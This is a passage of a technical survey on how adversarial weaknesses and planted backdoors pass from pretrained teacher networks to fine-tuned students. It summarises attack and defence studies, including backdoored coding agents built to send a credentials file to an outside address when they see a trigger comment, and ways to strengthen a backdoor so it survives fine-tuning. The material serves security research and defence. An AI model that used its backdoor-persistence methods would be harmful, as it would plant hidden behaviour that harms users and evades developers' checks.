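Here *D* is the straight-line distance between the two representations, *d* measures how much the photograph has visibly changed, and *P* is the budget for that change. For *d* they used structural dissimilarity, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in two images and runs from 0 (identical) to 1. They chose it because the usual distance between pixel values weights every pixel equally, and attacks using that distance often left marks like tattoos on the faces. The attack program adds a penalty to *D* whenever the change exceeds the budget, then adjusts the pixels for 2,000 steps. This took about two minutes per image on one graphics processor.

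The attacker needs one image of the target, but no image from the student's training set. For a non-targeted attack, Wang and colleagues took target images from five different classes and used whichever one the altered photograph could match most closely. They assumed the attacker knew the teacher and the number of frozen layers. Public tutorials often revealed both, and in some cases a few test queries could also identify the teacher.

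### Success rates on four students

Wang and colleagues attacked the most accurate student for each of their four tasks. They made 1,000 attempts of each kind per student, each starting from a photograph the student had classified correctly.

| Student | Layers frozen | Budget *P* | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
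| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 0.01 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Another passage in the paper gives the traffic-sign budget as 0.005, with the same success rates. The source and target photographs were paired at random, so many attempts had to pass off a man as a woman or overcome differences in lighting, hair colour and skin tone. An attacker who chose a source resembling the target could do better.

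For a targeted attack to work, the student must still compute what the teacher computes at the attacked layer, and a faint change to the pixels must be enough to imitate the target there. The face and iris students met both conditions at layer 15, the last layer before the head. The traffic-sign student's layer 10 was still identical to the teacher's, but imitating a target at that depth is harder because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a small change can hardly rearrange the lines and edges that shallower layers respond to. The size of the layer's output probably matters too. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, layer 15 of a standard VGG network outputs 4,096 numbers and layer 10 about 400,000, while the attacker has only 150,528 pixel values to adjust.

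The four students differed in task, teacher and budget as well as in the number of frozen layers, so the table cannot show that freezing caused the differences in attack success. Attacking one student at different depths gives better evidence. On faces, targeted success was at least 88.4% at layers 13 to 15 and fell to 1.2% when the attack aimed at layer 10 or below. On traffic signs, it peaked at layer 10, the last frozen one. It fell towards the input, where imitation is harder, and towards the output, where retraining had changed the layers and the attacker could no longer use the teacher to predict what the student would compute. The flower student had no frozen layers, and attacks on it had low success rates at every depth.

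A test with Microsoft's toolkit comes closest to a direct comparison of freezing and retraining. Wang and colleagues trained a second student on the same 102 types of flower, with every copied layer frozen. With the same budget of 0.003, targeted attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the fully fine-tuned student. The teachers also differed (VGG16 and ResNet50), but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In this case the fully fine-tuned student was also more accurate, at 95.59% against 82.25%.

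The perfect non-targeted score on irises is weak evidence of the attack's strength. Non-targeted success stayed near 100% whichever layer the attackers chose, because the iris student was so sensitive that almost any disturbance made it fail. Deleting a random 2% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%.

### Fully fine-tuned students

These results suggest that full fine-tuning protects a student, but Wang and colleagues found an exception. They followed PyTorch's tutorial at the time to build two classifiers that distinguish ants from bees, freezing the copied layers in one and fine-tuning all of them in the other. With a budget of only 0.001, the attack succeeded in 88.0% of attempts on the student with frozen layers and 87.4% on the fully fine-tuned student.

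They attributed this to the tutorial's settings. Every layer was free to change, but the student trained for only 25 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.001, so its weights probably stayed close to the teacher's. The flower student had trained for 150 passes at ten times that learning rate. The two targeted rates are not directly comparable, because with only two classes, every misclassified ant is labeled a bee and counts as a hit on the target. The flower student's non-targeted rate of 37.25% is a fairer comparison, and it is still far below 87.4%.

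Later experiments showed that longer fine-tuning does not always remove the weakness either. They used a simpler attack that needs no target image, from *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019). The attacker alters a photograph so that one chosen unit in the teacher's last layer before the head gives a very large value while the others stay near zero. A linear head only adds up weighted values, so it picks the class with the largest weight on that unit, whatever the photograph shows. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) notes a possible defence, which is to use a classifier that takes account of the usual pattern of values in a representation instead of only adding them up.

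Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tried this attack on students of an ImageNet ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet50. The fine-tuned students trained for 30,000 steps, with settings chosen for accuracy. The figures are the share of photographs the student first classified correctly but got wrong once they were altered.

| Student's task | Head only retrained | Full fine-tuning | Trained from scratch |
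|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 96.06% | 89.36% | 5.99% |
| Human actions | 92.49% | 73.75% | 5.82% |
| Indoor scenes | 88.95% | 54.75% | 6.73% |
| Bird species | 96.47% | 50.33% | 6.14% |
| Flowers | 86.40% | 14.07% | 3.00% |

Chin and colleagues found that, across tasks and training methods, the attack succeeded less often the further a student had moved from its teacher, whether they measured the distance between weights or between representations. How far the student has moved therefore matters more than how many layers its developer unfroze. For example, the dog student's breeds were already among the ImageNet classes, and retraining only the head gave slightly better accuracy than retraining everything.

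Two popular ways of improving fine-tuning often made the attack more successful. One penalises differences between the student's weights and the teacher's, and the other, DELTA, penalises differences between their representations. DELTA was the most accurate method on all five tasks, but it raised the attack's success rate from 14.07% to 43.65% on flowers and from 73.75% to 93.51% on actions.

Each pixel value in the photographs could change by up to 40% of the full range, which a person would easily notice. Networks trained from scratch withstood the same altered photographs in at least 93% of cases, so visible damage alone does not explain the result. The experiment shows that fine-tuned students share the teacher's weakness, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could exploit that weakness unnoticed.

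All these image students were convolutional networks of designs from 2018 or earlier. The argument about matching representations applies to any network whose upper layers receive only the output of frozen ones, so in principle it also applies to newer image encoders, such as transformers. But the success rates depend on how closely a faint change to an image can imitate a deep representation, which may differ between encoders. We therefore can't tell from these older results how vulnerable the students of 2026 are.

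### Ordinary adversarial examples made on the teacher

A more direct attack is to make an ordinary adversarial example that fools the teacher and hope it fools the student too. Wang and colleagues tested this with a strong attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. On each of the four tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled the student. Wang and colleagues explained that the attack finds changes that cross the boundaries between the teacher's classes, and that the student's boundaries lie elsewhere because it has a new head for other classes.

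Two years later, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found the opposite in a different setting. Their teacher recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the student learned to recognise digits from the USPS collection using 74 training images. They made adversarial examples on the teacher with the fast gradient sign method, moving every pixel value by a sixteenth of the full range. The student had classified all the original images correctly, but its accuracy on the altered ones was 17.53%. A network trained from scratch on the same 74 images kept over 80% accuracy.

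The main difference is that the teacher and student had the same ten labels. A change that makes the teacher classify a 3 as an 8 crosses the teacher's boundary between those digits. The student has to separate the same digits, and it started from the teacher's boundary. Zhang and colleagues noted that this simple attack is hard to apply when the teacher's and student's labels differ, as they did for all of Wang's students.

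They also tested two sibling networks, both fine-tuned from a third network trained on house numbers, each on one of the digit collections. Adversarial examples made on one sibling reduced the other's accuracy to 70.59%, so sharing an ancestor also made a network more vulnerable, though much less than being fine-tuned directly from the attacked network. On another digit task, a teacher trained on images more similar to the student's produced a more accurate student, but the teacher's adversarial examples also fooled that student more easily.

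For the USPS student, examples made on its MNIST teacher did even more damage than examples made directly on the student, although the student's own gradients should be the better guide. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made students harder to attack through their own gradients, which may help explain this result. In one case, a student kept 84.96% accuracy under such an attack, compared with 50.86% for a network trained from scratch. The loss of fine-tuned students tended to change less steeply as the pixels changed, so a single step along the gradient raised it less. The experiment did not include multi-step attacks, which are stronger.

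Different labels do not fully explain why Wang's direct attack failed. In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) attacked a student that sorted small pictures into ten classes using the frozen layers of an ImageNet network. They used only the teacher's ImageNet labels and knew nothing about the student's classes. For each picture, they chose a label that the teacher rated as fairly likely, then altered the pixels over 80 steps to raise that rating. They changed each pixel value by at most about 3% of the full range. The student's error rose from 22.10% to 66.19%.

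Random noise of the same size raised the error to 44.38%, so about half of the increase came from the student's sensitivity to any disturbance. The crafted changes added roughly 22 points more. The remaining difference from Wang's result probably comes from the strength of each attack. An attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the teacher can stop just past one of the teacher's boundaries, where the representation may have moved very little. Abdelkader and colleagues used the full change allowed to move the image towards another class, which can shift the representation far enough to make a different head misclassify it. The two experiments also differed in their networks and tasks, so this explanation remains untested.

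### Defences that disturb the match

The representation-matching attack depends on precise changes to the pixels and on the student closely resembling the teacher. Wang and colleagues proposed defences that target both conditions.

The first defence deletes randomly chosen pixels before the student classifies an image, repeats this three times and takes a majority vote. On faces, deleting about 40% of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 98.55% to 91.4%. Non-targeted attacks still succeeded 92.47% of the time. The defence needs no retraining, so developers can add it to a student already in use. It was useless for iris recognition because that student could not handle missing pixels. An attacker who knows about the deletions can also account for them when crafting an image, which makes the image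 more resistant to the defence.

The second defence retrains the student to move its representation away from the teacher's. It starts from a finished student, unfreezes every layer, and trains on the same data with an added condition:

minimise the classification loss subject to Σ ‖ |W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x)) ‖ > D_th

The sum runs over the training images, and S_K(x) is the student's representation at layer *K*. The factor |W| multiplies each unit's difference by the total strength of its connections to the next layer, so differences in influential units count more. The threshold D_th sets how far the student has to move. A developer can raise it gradually as long as accuracy remains acceptable.

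On faces, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.87%, while accuracy fell only from 98.55% to 95.69%. On irises, the success rate fell to 12.6%, from a starting value given as 100% for this test. Accuracy on irises rose from 88.27% to 91.0% because the retraining happened to find a better solution. The retraining also hid which teacher the student came from. Retraining the face student took two hours, compared with several minutes for ordinary training.

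The defence did little against non-targeted attacks, which still succeeded in 91.45% of attempts on faces and 94.83% on irises. Most altered photographs no longer passed for the intended person, but the student still misidentified them. The defence would help a good deal with a lock that opens for one particular face, but it would hardly help a system that has to recognise a wanted person, because any misidentification lets that person escape detection.

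Wang and colleagues also proposed training several students from different teachers and letting them vote. An image crafted on one teacher might then fool only one of the students. The team did not measure how well this worked, and pointed out that an attacker could try to match the representations of all the teachers at once. Other researchers with access to the networks' weights had already broken combined defences of this kind.

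### Checking an answer with pairs of classes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, tried to stop non-targeted attacks as well. They kept the vulnerable student and added small networks to check its answers, each of which distinguishes only two classes. To make one, the developer removes the parts of a network that images of those two classes rarely activate, then retrains the rest. The resulting network is very different from the teacher.

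Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of Anna so that the student classifies it as Beth. The system then picks five checkers at random, each of which distinguishes Beth from one other person, and rejects the photograph unless all five classify it as Beth. For a genuine photograph of Beth, all five should do so. In a system that covers 83 people, Anna will seldom be among the five alternatives, but a checker that the alteration does not fool still has no particular tendency to favor Beth over the other person. If each checker picked Beth half the time, independently of the others, all five would pick her in only one case out of 32.

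With five checkers, the system rejected over 91% of the crafted images in tests on faces and traffic signs, and took about two seconds. Wu and colleagues reported comparable rates of about 20% for faces and 40% for traffic signs with Wang's defences, and said their system had a particular advantage against non-targeted attacks.

The system loses up to 10 points of accuracy because a single mistaken checker can reject a genuine photograph. The number of checkers also grows with the square of the number of classes. Covering every pair among 83 people takes 3,403 networks, although the system uses only five per photograph.

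### Learning the features without copying the weights

Chin and colleagues approached the problem with a training method called Renofeation. It starts the student from random weights and trains it on the new task, while using distillation to pull its representation towards the teacher's at several layers. To keep the student from matching the teacher too exactly, the method randomly drops 10% of the features during training and averages the weights from many points late in training to produce the final student.

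They compared four students of ResNet-18 on each task. Each cell below shows accuracy on ordinary photographs, followed by the success rate of the attack that drives one unit to a very large value.

| Student's task | DELTA, copied weights | DELTA, random starting weights | Renofeation | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 84.39 / 95.65 | 82.49 / 37.93 | 78.11 / 9.83 | 70.77 / 5.99 |
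| Human actions | 77.69 / 93.51 | 76.79 / 60.83 | 79.07 / 7.16 | 51.90 / 5.82 |
| Indoor scenes | 78.36 / 79.71 | 77.39 / 38.48 | 76.79 / 11.08 | 59.93 / 6.73 |
| Bird species | 78.75 / 58.83 | 77.58 / 7.28 | 79.03 / 3.41 | 69.76 / 6.14 |
| Flowers | 95.90 / 43.65 | 94.49 / 14.30 | 95.59 / 2.86 | 87.38 / 3.00 |

The students in the first two columns both learned to imitate the teacher's representation and differed only in their starting weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of copying weights. Starting from random weights instead of the teacher's lowered accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points, but it cut the attack's average success rate from 74% to 32%. Chin and colleagues suggest that distillation makes the two networks agree only on the student's few training images, while copied weights make them alike on every other image too, including ones that an attacker has altered.

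The two extra measures brought the average success rate down to about 7%, close to that of a network trained from scratch. Accuracy stayed within about two points of DELTA's on four of the tasks but was six points lower on the remaining one, dog breeds. The teacher had learned those breeds from ImageNet, and the student's own photographs were probably too few to recover all of that learning.

Renofeation still worked with a third of the training images, reaching 61.75% accuracy on birds, compared with 63.41% for DELTA and 26.10% for a network trained from scratch. Its main drawback is longer training, because networks that started from random weights trained for 90,000 steps while fine-tuned ones needed 30,000. It also protects only against images crafted on the teacher, so an attacker who obtained the student's weights could attack the student directly.

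### Copying only the weights that the task uses

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS*, sought a compromise that keeps most of the copied weights. A teacher trained for many purposes contains weights that a particular student does not need. Ordinary fine-tuning copies them anyway, and training on the student's small dataset changes them little, so the student inherits any weakness that depends on them. The method borrows an idea from software engineering, where a programmer who reuses a library can remove code that the new program never runs, along with the bugs in it.

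ReMoS runs the student's training images through the teacher and counts how often each unit's output exceeds a threshold. A weight connects two units, and its coverage is the sum of their counts. The method then ranks all the weights twice, once by coverage and once by size, and gives each weight a score:

score = rank by coverage − rank by size

The method keeps weights with high scores, sets the rest to zero, and then fine-tunes the network as usual. High coverage means that the new task uses a weight often. The method favours small weights because large ones carry more of what the teacher learned, which may include whatever makes it vulnerable. Most of the large weights it removed were in the deep layers, as one would expect if those layers are the most specialised.

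Ziqi Zhang and colleagues tested ReMoS on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with the same five tasks and the same attack on the last layer before the head. With ordinary fine-tuning, the attack succeeded more than half the time in eight of the ten cases. ReMoS cut the attack's success rate by 75% on average for ResNet-18 and 78% for ResNet-50, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. Removing the smallest weights instead, a common way to shrink a network, did not help. Choosing the weights took a few minutes, and training progressed about as fast as ordinary fine-tuning.

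In the same tests, Renofeation's students were less accurate than fine-tuned ones, especially with ResNet-50, whereas Chin and colleagues had found them competitive on that network. Training time may explain much of the disagreement. Ziqi Zhang and colleagues gave every method 30,000 training steps, a third of what Chin and colleagues had used for networks with random starting weights, and used a higher learning rate. A network that starts from random weights needs more steps to catch up, so the comparison favours methods that copy the teacher's weights. It is still a fair test for a developer who chose transfer learning to save time.

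ReMoS was less effective on language models. Words cannot be altered slightly, as pixels can, so the attacks on BERT and RoBERTa replaced words until the classification changed. Fine-tuned students misjudged 79.80% of the altered texts on average, and ReMoS reduced this by about 40% while lowering accuracy by about 1%. With ReMoS, a BERT student that classified the sentiment of short texts still misjudged 62.23% of the altered ones, down from 85.30%. The attacker in this test also had the student's own dataset, which was a large advantage over Wang's attacker.

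*Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) took the same approach further by removing the weights that a new task does not need before anyone reuses the teacher. A developer who wants to recognise birds, for example, would receive only the weights relevant to birds. Like ReMoS, this can remove only weaknesses that depend on the discarded weights, so any that depend on features the student needs will remain.

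## Backdoors that pass from teacher to student

The weaknesses described so far were accidents of the teacher's training, but an attacker who supplies the teacher can also plant one deliberately. A backdoor is behaviour that a network shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The network works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. The usual measure is the attack success rate, here the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wanted.

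A trigger can be a sticker in the corner of a photograph, a rare word in a text or a comment in a computer program. It doesn't have to be part of the content. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) gave language models backdoors that responded only to the length of a text, and these worked more than 96% of the time.

### Why a new head should remove a backdoor

Suppose an attacker releases a face recogniser that identifies anyone wearing a certain sticker as person 7. A student's new head has no class for person 7, so the sticker can't produce that label. Retraining may also disrupt whatever link remains in the copied layers. The teacher also has no classes for the people worth impersonating, who are in the student's task.

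Until 2019, this reasoning suggested that an attacker had to tamper with the student itself, in the short time between its training and its use. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed in *Regula Sub-rosa* that a backdoor in the teacher could still reach the student.

They tied the trigger to a representation instead of a label. Wang's team had altered a photograph to match the target's representation at the teacher's layer *K*. Yao and colleagues instead altered the teacher's weights, so that one fixed trigger produced such a match for any photograph:

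T_K(x with trigger) ≈ T_K(x_t)

Here x_t is an ordinary image of the target. As in Wang's attack, the match carries over to any student that freezes the first *K* layers. If the student recognises the target correctly, it will label any input that carries the trigger as the target. The released teacher has no class for the target, so the backdoor has no effect until a developer trains a student with a class for that person.

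Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with a trigger that covered 4% of the image. The attacker had between 3 and 50 images of the target and none of the student's training data.

| Student's task | Layers frozen | Attack success | Attack success with one target image | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with a clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5 to 9 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
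| US traffic signs, 17 types | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces, 65 people | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises, 520 people | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The iris student was fine-tuned from a face recogniser, so the teacher's and student's tasks did not have to be alike for the backdoor to pass. The face student lost 5.6 points of accuracy, but its developer would notice the loss only by training a second student from a clean teacher.

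In three further tests, the attacker's images came from a different source than the student's. With smartphone pictures of stop signs in the street, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against a US traffic-sign student. With irises cropped from photographs on the web, it succeeded 90.8% of the time against a student trained on the irises of eight volunteers. In the last test, the attacker targeted likely future presidents and waited for one of them to be added to a recognition system. This attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with one politician as the target and 60% of the time with nine at once.

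The attack depended on the student's developer freezing the right layers, which an attacker can encourage by recommending them in the teacher's instructions. When the backdoor was in layer 14 and the developer also retrained layers below it, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. Yao and colleagues also tried placing the backdoor in shallower layers, which have far more outputs, but training the teacher usually failed there, as Wang's attack had. They thought an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

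### What one training step does to a backdoor

Later experiments found that backdoors can survive full fine-tuning, although the 2019 result suggests that they survive only in frozen layers. When every weight may change, whether a backdoor survives depends on whether the changes happen to damage it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) estimated this with a short calculation in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

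Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. A low loss means a strong backdoor. G_bd is the gradient of this loss, and G_cl is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the student's clean data. One step of benign training moves the weights by −η · G_cl, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying each weight's movement by the rate at which the backdoor loss changes with that weight, and adding up the results, gives

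L_bd after the step ≈ L_bd before − η (G_bd · G_cl)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. Suppose a network has only two weights, with a clean gradient of (2, −1), a backdoor gradient of (1, 3) and a learning rate of 0.1. The step lowers the first weight by 0.2, which reduces the backdoor loss by 0.2. It raises the second by 0.1, which increases the backdoor loss by 0.3. The backdoor loss therefore rises by 0.1, and the backdoor becomes slightly weaker. If the second entry of the clean gradient were +1, the step would strengthen the backdoor instead.

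The student's clean training data seldom contain the trigger, so the network usually has no examples from which to learn to ignore it, and training damages the backdoor only as a side effect. Length triggers are an exception because ordinary texts can be long too. Wen and colleagues mixed 100 correctly labelled texts of the trigger length into the training data. For a backdoor that needed one exact length, the success rate fell to 78.12%, but a backdoor that responded to any text above a certain length still worked 94.90% of the time.

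The formula also accounts for the frozen layers in the 2019 work. If the step does not change a weight, that weight drops out of the sum, so the loss of a backdoor that depends only on frozen weights does not change.

By this estimate, survival depends on how strong the backdoor is at the start and on how far the clean gradient points the same way as the backdoor gradient. Zhan and colleagues call the second quantity compatibility and compute it as

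C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

where ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. A negative value means that clean training works against the backdoor.

They tested both quantities on agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The teachers were three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. A certain comment in a program made the model send a file of credentials to an outside address. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean programming tasks, attack success fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. The 7-billion-weight model started with the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, which fits the estimate, though three models are too few to prove much.

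A better test used many variants of the 7-billion model. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, those with the weakest backdoors kept 23% attack success after fine-tuning, and those with the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants with similarly strong backdoors, the backdoors generally survived better when compatibility was higher. Zhan and colleagues then trained the backdoored models further before release to raise both backdoor strength and compatibility. The attacker in this test had no access to the developer's data, only to other examples of the same kind of task. The extra training raised attack success after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74% on the 7-billion model, from 8% to 21% on the smallest model and from 7% to 37% on the largest.

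The formula describes one small step, and both gradients change during training, so it cannot predict the result of 3,000 steps. The variants also separated strength from compatibility only roughly. But the formula does indicate which released models will keep their backdoors, and an attacker can use it to make a backdoor more likely to survive, so it captures part of the process.

After the fine-tuning, the agents went through reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's attempts at tasks when they earn a reward. This left the backdoors almost unchanged. Their success rates in the three original models went from 8% to 7%, stayed at 20%, and went from 7% to 8%. In one setting, where the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of six prompts out of 100. Zhan and colleagues do not settle why the backdoors persisted.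 One likely reason is that the reinforcement learning hardly changed the weights, since it used a hundredth of the earlier learning rate and a twentieth as many steps.

Planting the backdoor left one obvious warning sign in the largest model, whose score on a standard set of 300 programming tasks fell from 101 to 20. A developer who knew the clean model's score would have been suspicious.

### Modules that fine-tuning barely changes

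If survival depends on how much training disturbs the weights a backdoor uses, the same backdoor should survive better in some parts of a network than in others. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inject Once Survive Later* on OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They first fine-tuned a clean copy on several sets of tasks and measured how much each module changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that output movements and read the arm's position.

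They then planted a backdoor meant to make the robot fail its task when it saw an everyday object, such as a blue mug on the table. One copy of the model had the backdoor in the modules that fine-tuning barely changes, one in the modules it changes heavily, and one throughout. Afterward, they fine-tuned each copy on clean data. The figures below are averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

| Where the backdoor was | Tasks completed without the trigger | Tasks completed with the trigger | Reported attack success |
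|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changed modules | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| Whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Heavily changed modules | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |

The reported attack success rate compares the backdoored robot with a clean one, so it also counts failures the trigger didn't cause. The backdoor had practically disappeared from the robot that carried it in its heavily changed modules. On one set of tasks, that robot did slightly better with the trigger than without it, but the formula still gave an attack success rate of 15.3%.

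Training the backdoor into the whole model evidently placed part of it in modules that later fine-tuning would overwrite. Confining the backdoor to the stable modules more than doubled its survival. A student's new head is the most heavily changed module of all, because the developer replaces it entirely.

The comparison with the heavily changed modules is less certain. Zhou and colleagues report how the three robots behaved after fine-tuning, so the low score could partly mean that those modules never learned the backdoor well. The modules output movements and read the arm's position, which gives them little information for recognising a mug. Placing the backdoor in stable modules also worked on two other robot models, with 85.9% and 91.7% success, and on a real arm, with 79.8%. Even with a clean model, the real arm completed only 29.3% of its tasks.

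### Why the reported survival rates differ so widely

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99 to 100% of a backdoor's effect survived two rounds of clean fine-tuning. The models were small, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and had learned to judge whether film reviews were positive. The trigger made them refuse to answer. The first round used clean reviews, and the second used programming and mathematics problems.

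These results can be set beside the others:

| Backdoor | Student's training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yao, tied to layer 14 of a face recogniser | Only layers above 14 | 100% |
| Yao, the same | Layers below 14 as well | 0% |
| Zhan, 7-billion coding model | Clean programming tasks | 20% |
| Zhan, the same, strengthened before release | Clean programming tasks | 74% |
| Cui, 0.5-billion model, ordinary trigger | Clean reviews | 70% |
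| Cui, 1-billion model, ordinary trigger | Clean reviews | 4% |
| Cui, 1.5-billion model, optimised trigger | Reviews, then code and mathematics with reviews mixed in | 100% |
| Cui, the same | Reviews, then code and mathematics alone | 67% |

Much of the spread comes from how the attacker chose the trigger. Cui and colleagues chose triggers that made the backdoor and clean gradients point in similar directions. On the smallest model, their cosine similarity (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.60 for such a trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary one made of rare words. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the optimised trigger still worked every time and the ordinary one worked 70% of the time. Zhan's team tested the same explanation for why backdoors survive, but through the weights instead of the trigger.

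How the student is trained also affects whether the backdoor survives. The figures near 100% come from a developer who mixed old reviews into the second round to keep the model from forgetting how to judge them. Without the reviews, attack success fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from about 88% to 81%. Freezing selected weights preserved both the skill and the backdoor, but the model then learned little programming. Because the trigger's gradient is aligned with that of the review task, anything that maintains the skill tends to maintain the backdoor. The backdoor is somewhat more likely to fade if the developer doesn't try to preserve the teacher's original skill.

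A third influence is the difficulty of what the backdoor must make the model do. Cui's backdoor had to produce one fixed refusal sentence, while Zhan's agent had to issue an exact command with the right file and address in the middle of a long task. When Zhan and colleagues adapted Cui's method to their agents, the backdoor still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary trigger in the same experiment. The 40% is double the 20% in the table and came from an earlier arrangement of the data, in which the attacker's and the developer's examples partly overlapped. An attacker whose examples resemble the student's may therefore do better than the main results suggest, though the two experiments also differed in other details.

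Some of the highest percentages also depend on how Cui and colleagues define persistence, which is a backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning divided by its success rate before. One backdoor, which they made by directly editing the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, has a persistence of 100% after fine-tuning on the clean reviews, even though it worked only 53% of the time before and 54% after.

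### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

In the single-step estimate, clean training strengthens the backdoor if the inner product is positive. An attacker could in principle release a teacher whose backdoor is too weak to notice, and the student's developer would then strengthen it by training on clean data. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes image teachers built this way. The trigger had little effect on the released teacher but worked on its students, even when the developer retrained every layer on clean data. On average, attack success rose by 57 percentage points between teacher and student, and the best result was 97%.

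They compared their method with four earlier ones, including Yao's, on students whose dataset differed from the attacker's. The tasks were to classify aerial photographs, where the attacker's target class was "parking lot", and to find tumours in images of tissue, where it was "no tumour". The figures below are for ResNet-50 students and count only images from other classes that the student had not already assigned to the target class.

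| Method | Aerial photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 87.46% | 71.81% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 12.33% | 63.26% |
| FAB | 17.93% | 58.34% |
| Yao's latent backdoor | 0.14% | 1.89% |

Yao's backdoor fails here as it did in 2019, because these students retrained the layers it relies on. Strict counting makes a large difference on the tissue images. These have only two classes, so a student labels many of them "no tumour" with or without a trigger, and Yao's backdoor would have scored 57.02% on the usual measure.

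Jin and colleagues attribute their success mainly to training the teacher on the student's kind of task together with the backdoor. The attacker therefore has to guess what students will do and collect some similar data, and the paper makes no claim about unrelated tasks. This restricts an attacker more when the teacher is general-purpose, with thousands of different students, than when developers download it for a single purpose, such as reading medical scans.

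### Removing a backdoor by retraining or pruning

The simplest defence is to retrain more of the network for longer. This removed Yao's backdoor completely once the right layers were included, but with a fixed amount of data, the student's accuracy fell as more layers changed. On the 7-billion-parameter coding model, Zhan and colleagues found that another 3,100 steps on the same clean examples lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. Continuing from near that point with 3,100 steps on new examples lowered it to 2%. New examples thus seem to help more than repeated ones, perhaps because the gradient from clean examples shrinks once the model has learned them. But the new examples were records of failed attempts at programming tasks, and Zhan and colleagues did not establish that the agent still performed its tasks well afterwards.

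Pruning removes units that clean inputs rarely activate, on the theory that a backdoor relies on units the network otherwise barely uses. Against the latent backdoor in the face student, attack success began to fall only after a quarter of the units had been removed. Yao and colleagues judged the loss of accuracy too large for practical use, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as a fall to below 11.5% in one passage and a fall of 11% in another. The theory also fits this backdoor poorly. The trigger produces the same representation as a genuine photograph of the target, so it probably activates units that the student needs to recognise that person.

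Resetting suspicious modules did little to stop the attack on the robot model either. When Zhou and colleagues reset up to 20% of the modules, the attack still succeeded 90.4% of the time.

A developer can instead screen the network's inputs without changing the network. Cui and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand carried a trigger, only about one in a hundred flagged inputs would contain one.

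Testing the teacher before use is unreliable when the backdoor is still dormant. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Six either could not remove the backdoor without substantially reducing performance or appeared to work until clean fine-tuning brought it back. The seventh could detect and repair the backdoor, but only in one family of image models. Developers therefore have reason to test the finished student as well as the teacher.

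### Reading the trigger from the weights

Most methods for finding an unknown trigger run the suspect model many times and search for an input that makes it misbehave. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for it in the weights alone. The method needs the suspect model, the trusted base model from which someone fine-tuned it, and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed:

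ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

The method is based on the idea that a model which has learned to respond to a particular word must have changed in the early layers that process it. The method calculates how strongly ΔW acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each score is above the average for the clean models, and treats the token with the highest result as the suspected trigger.

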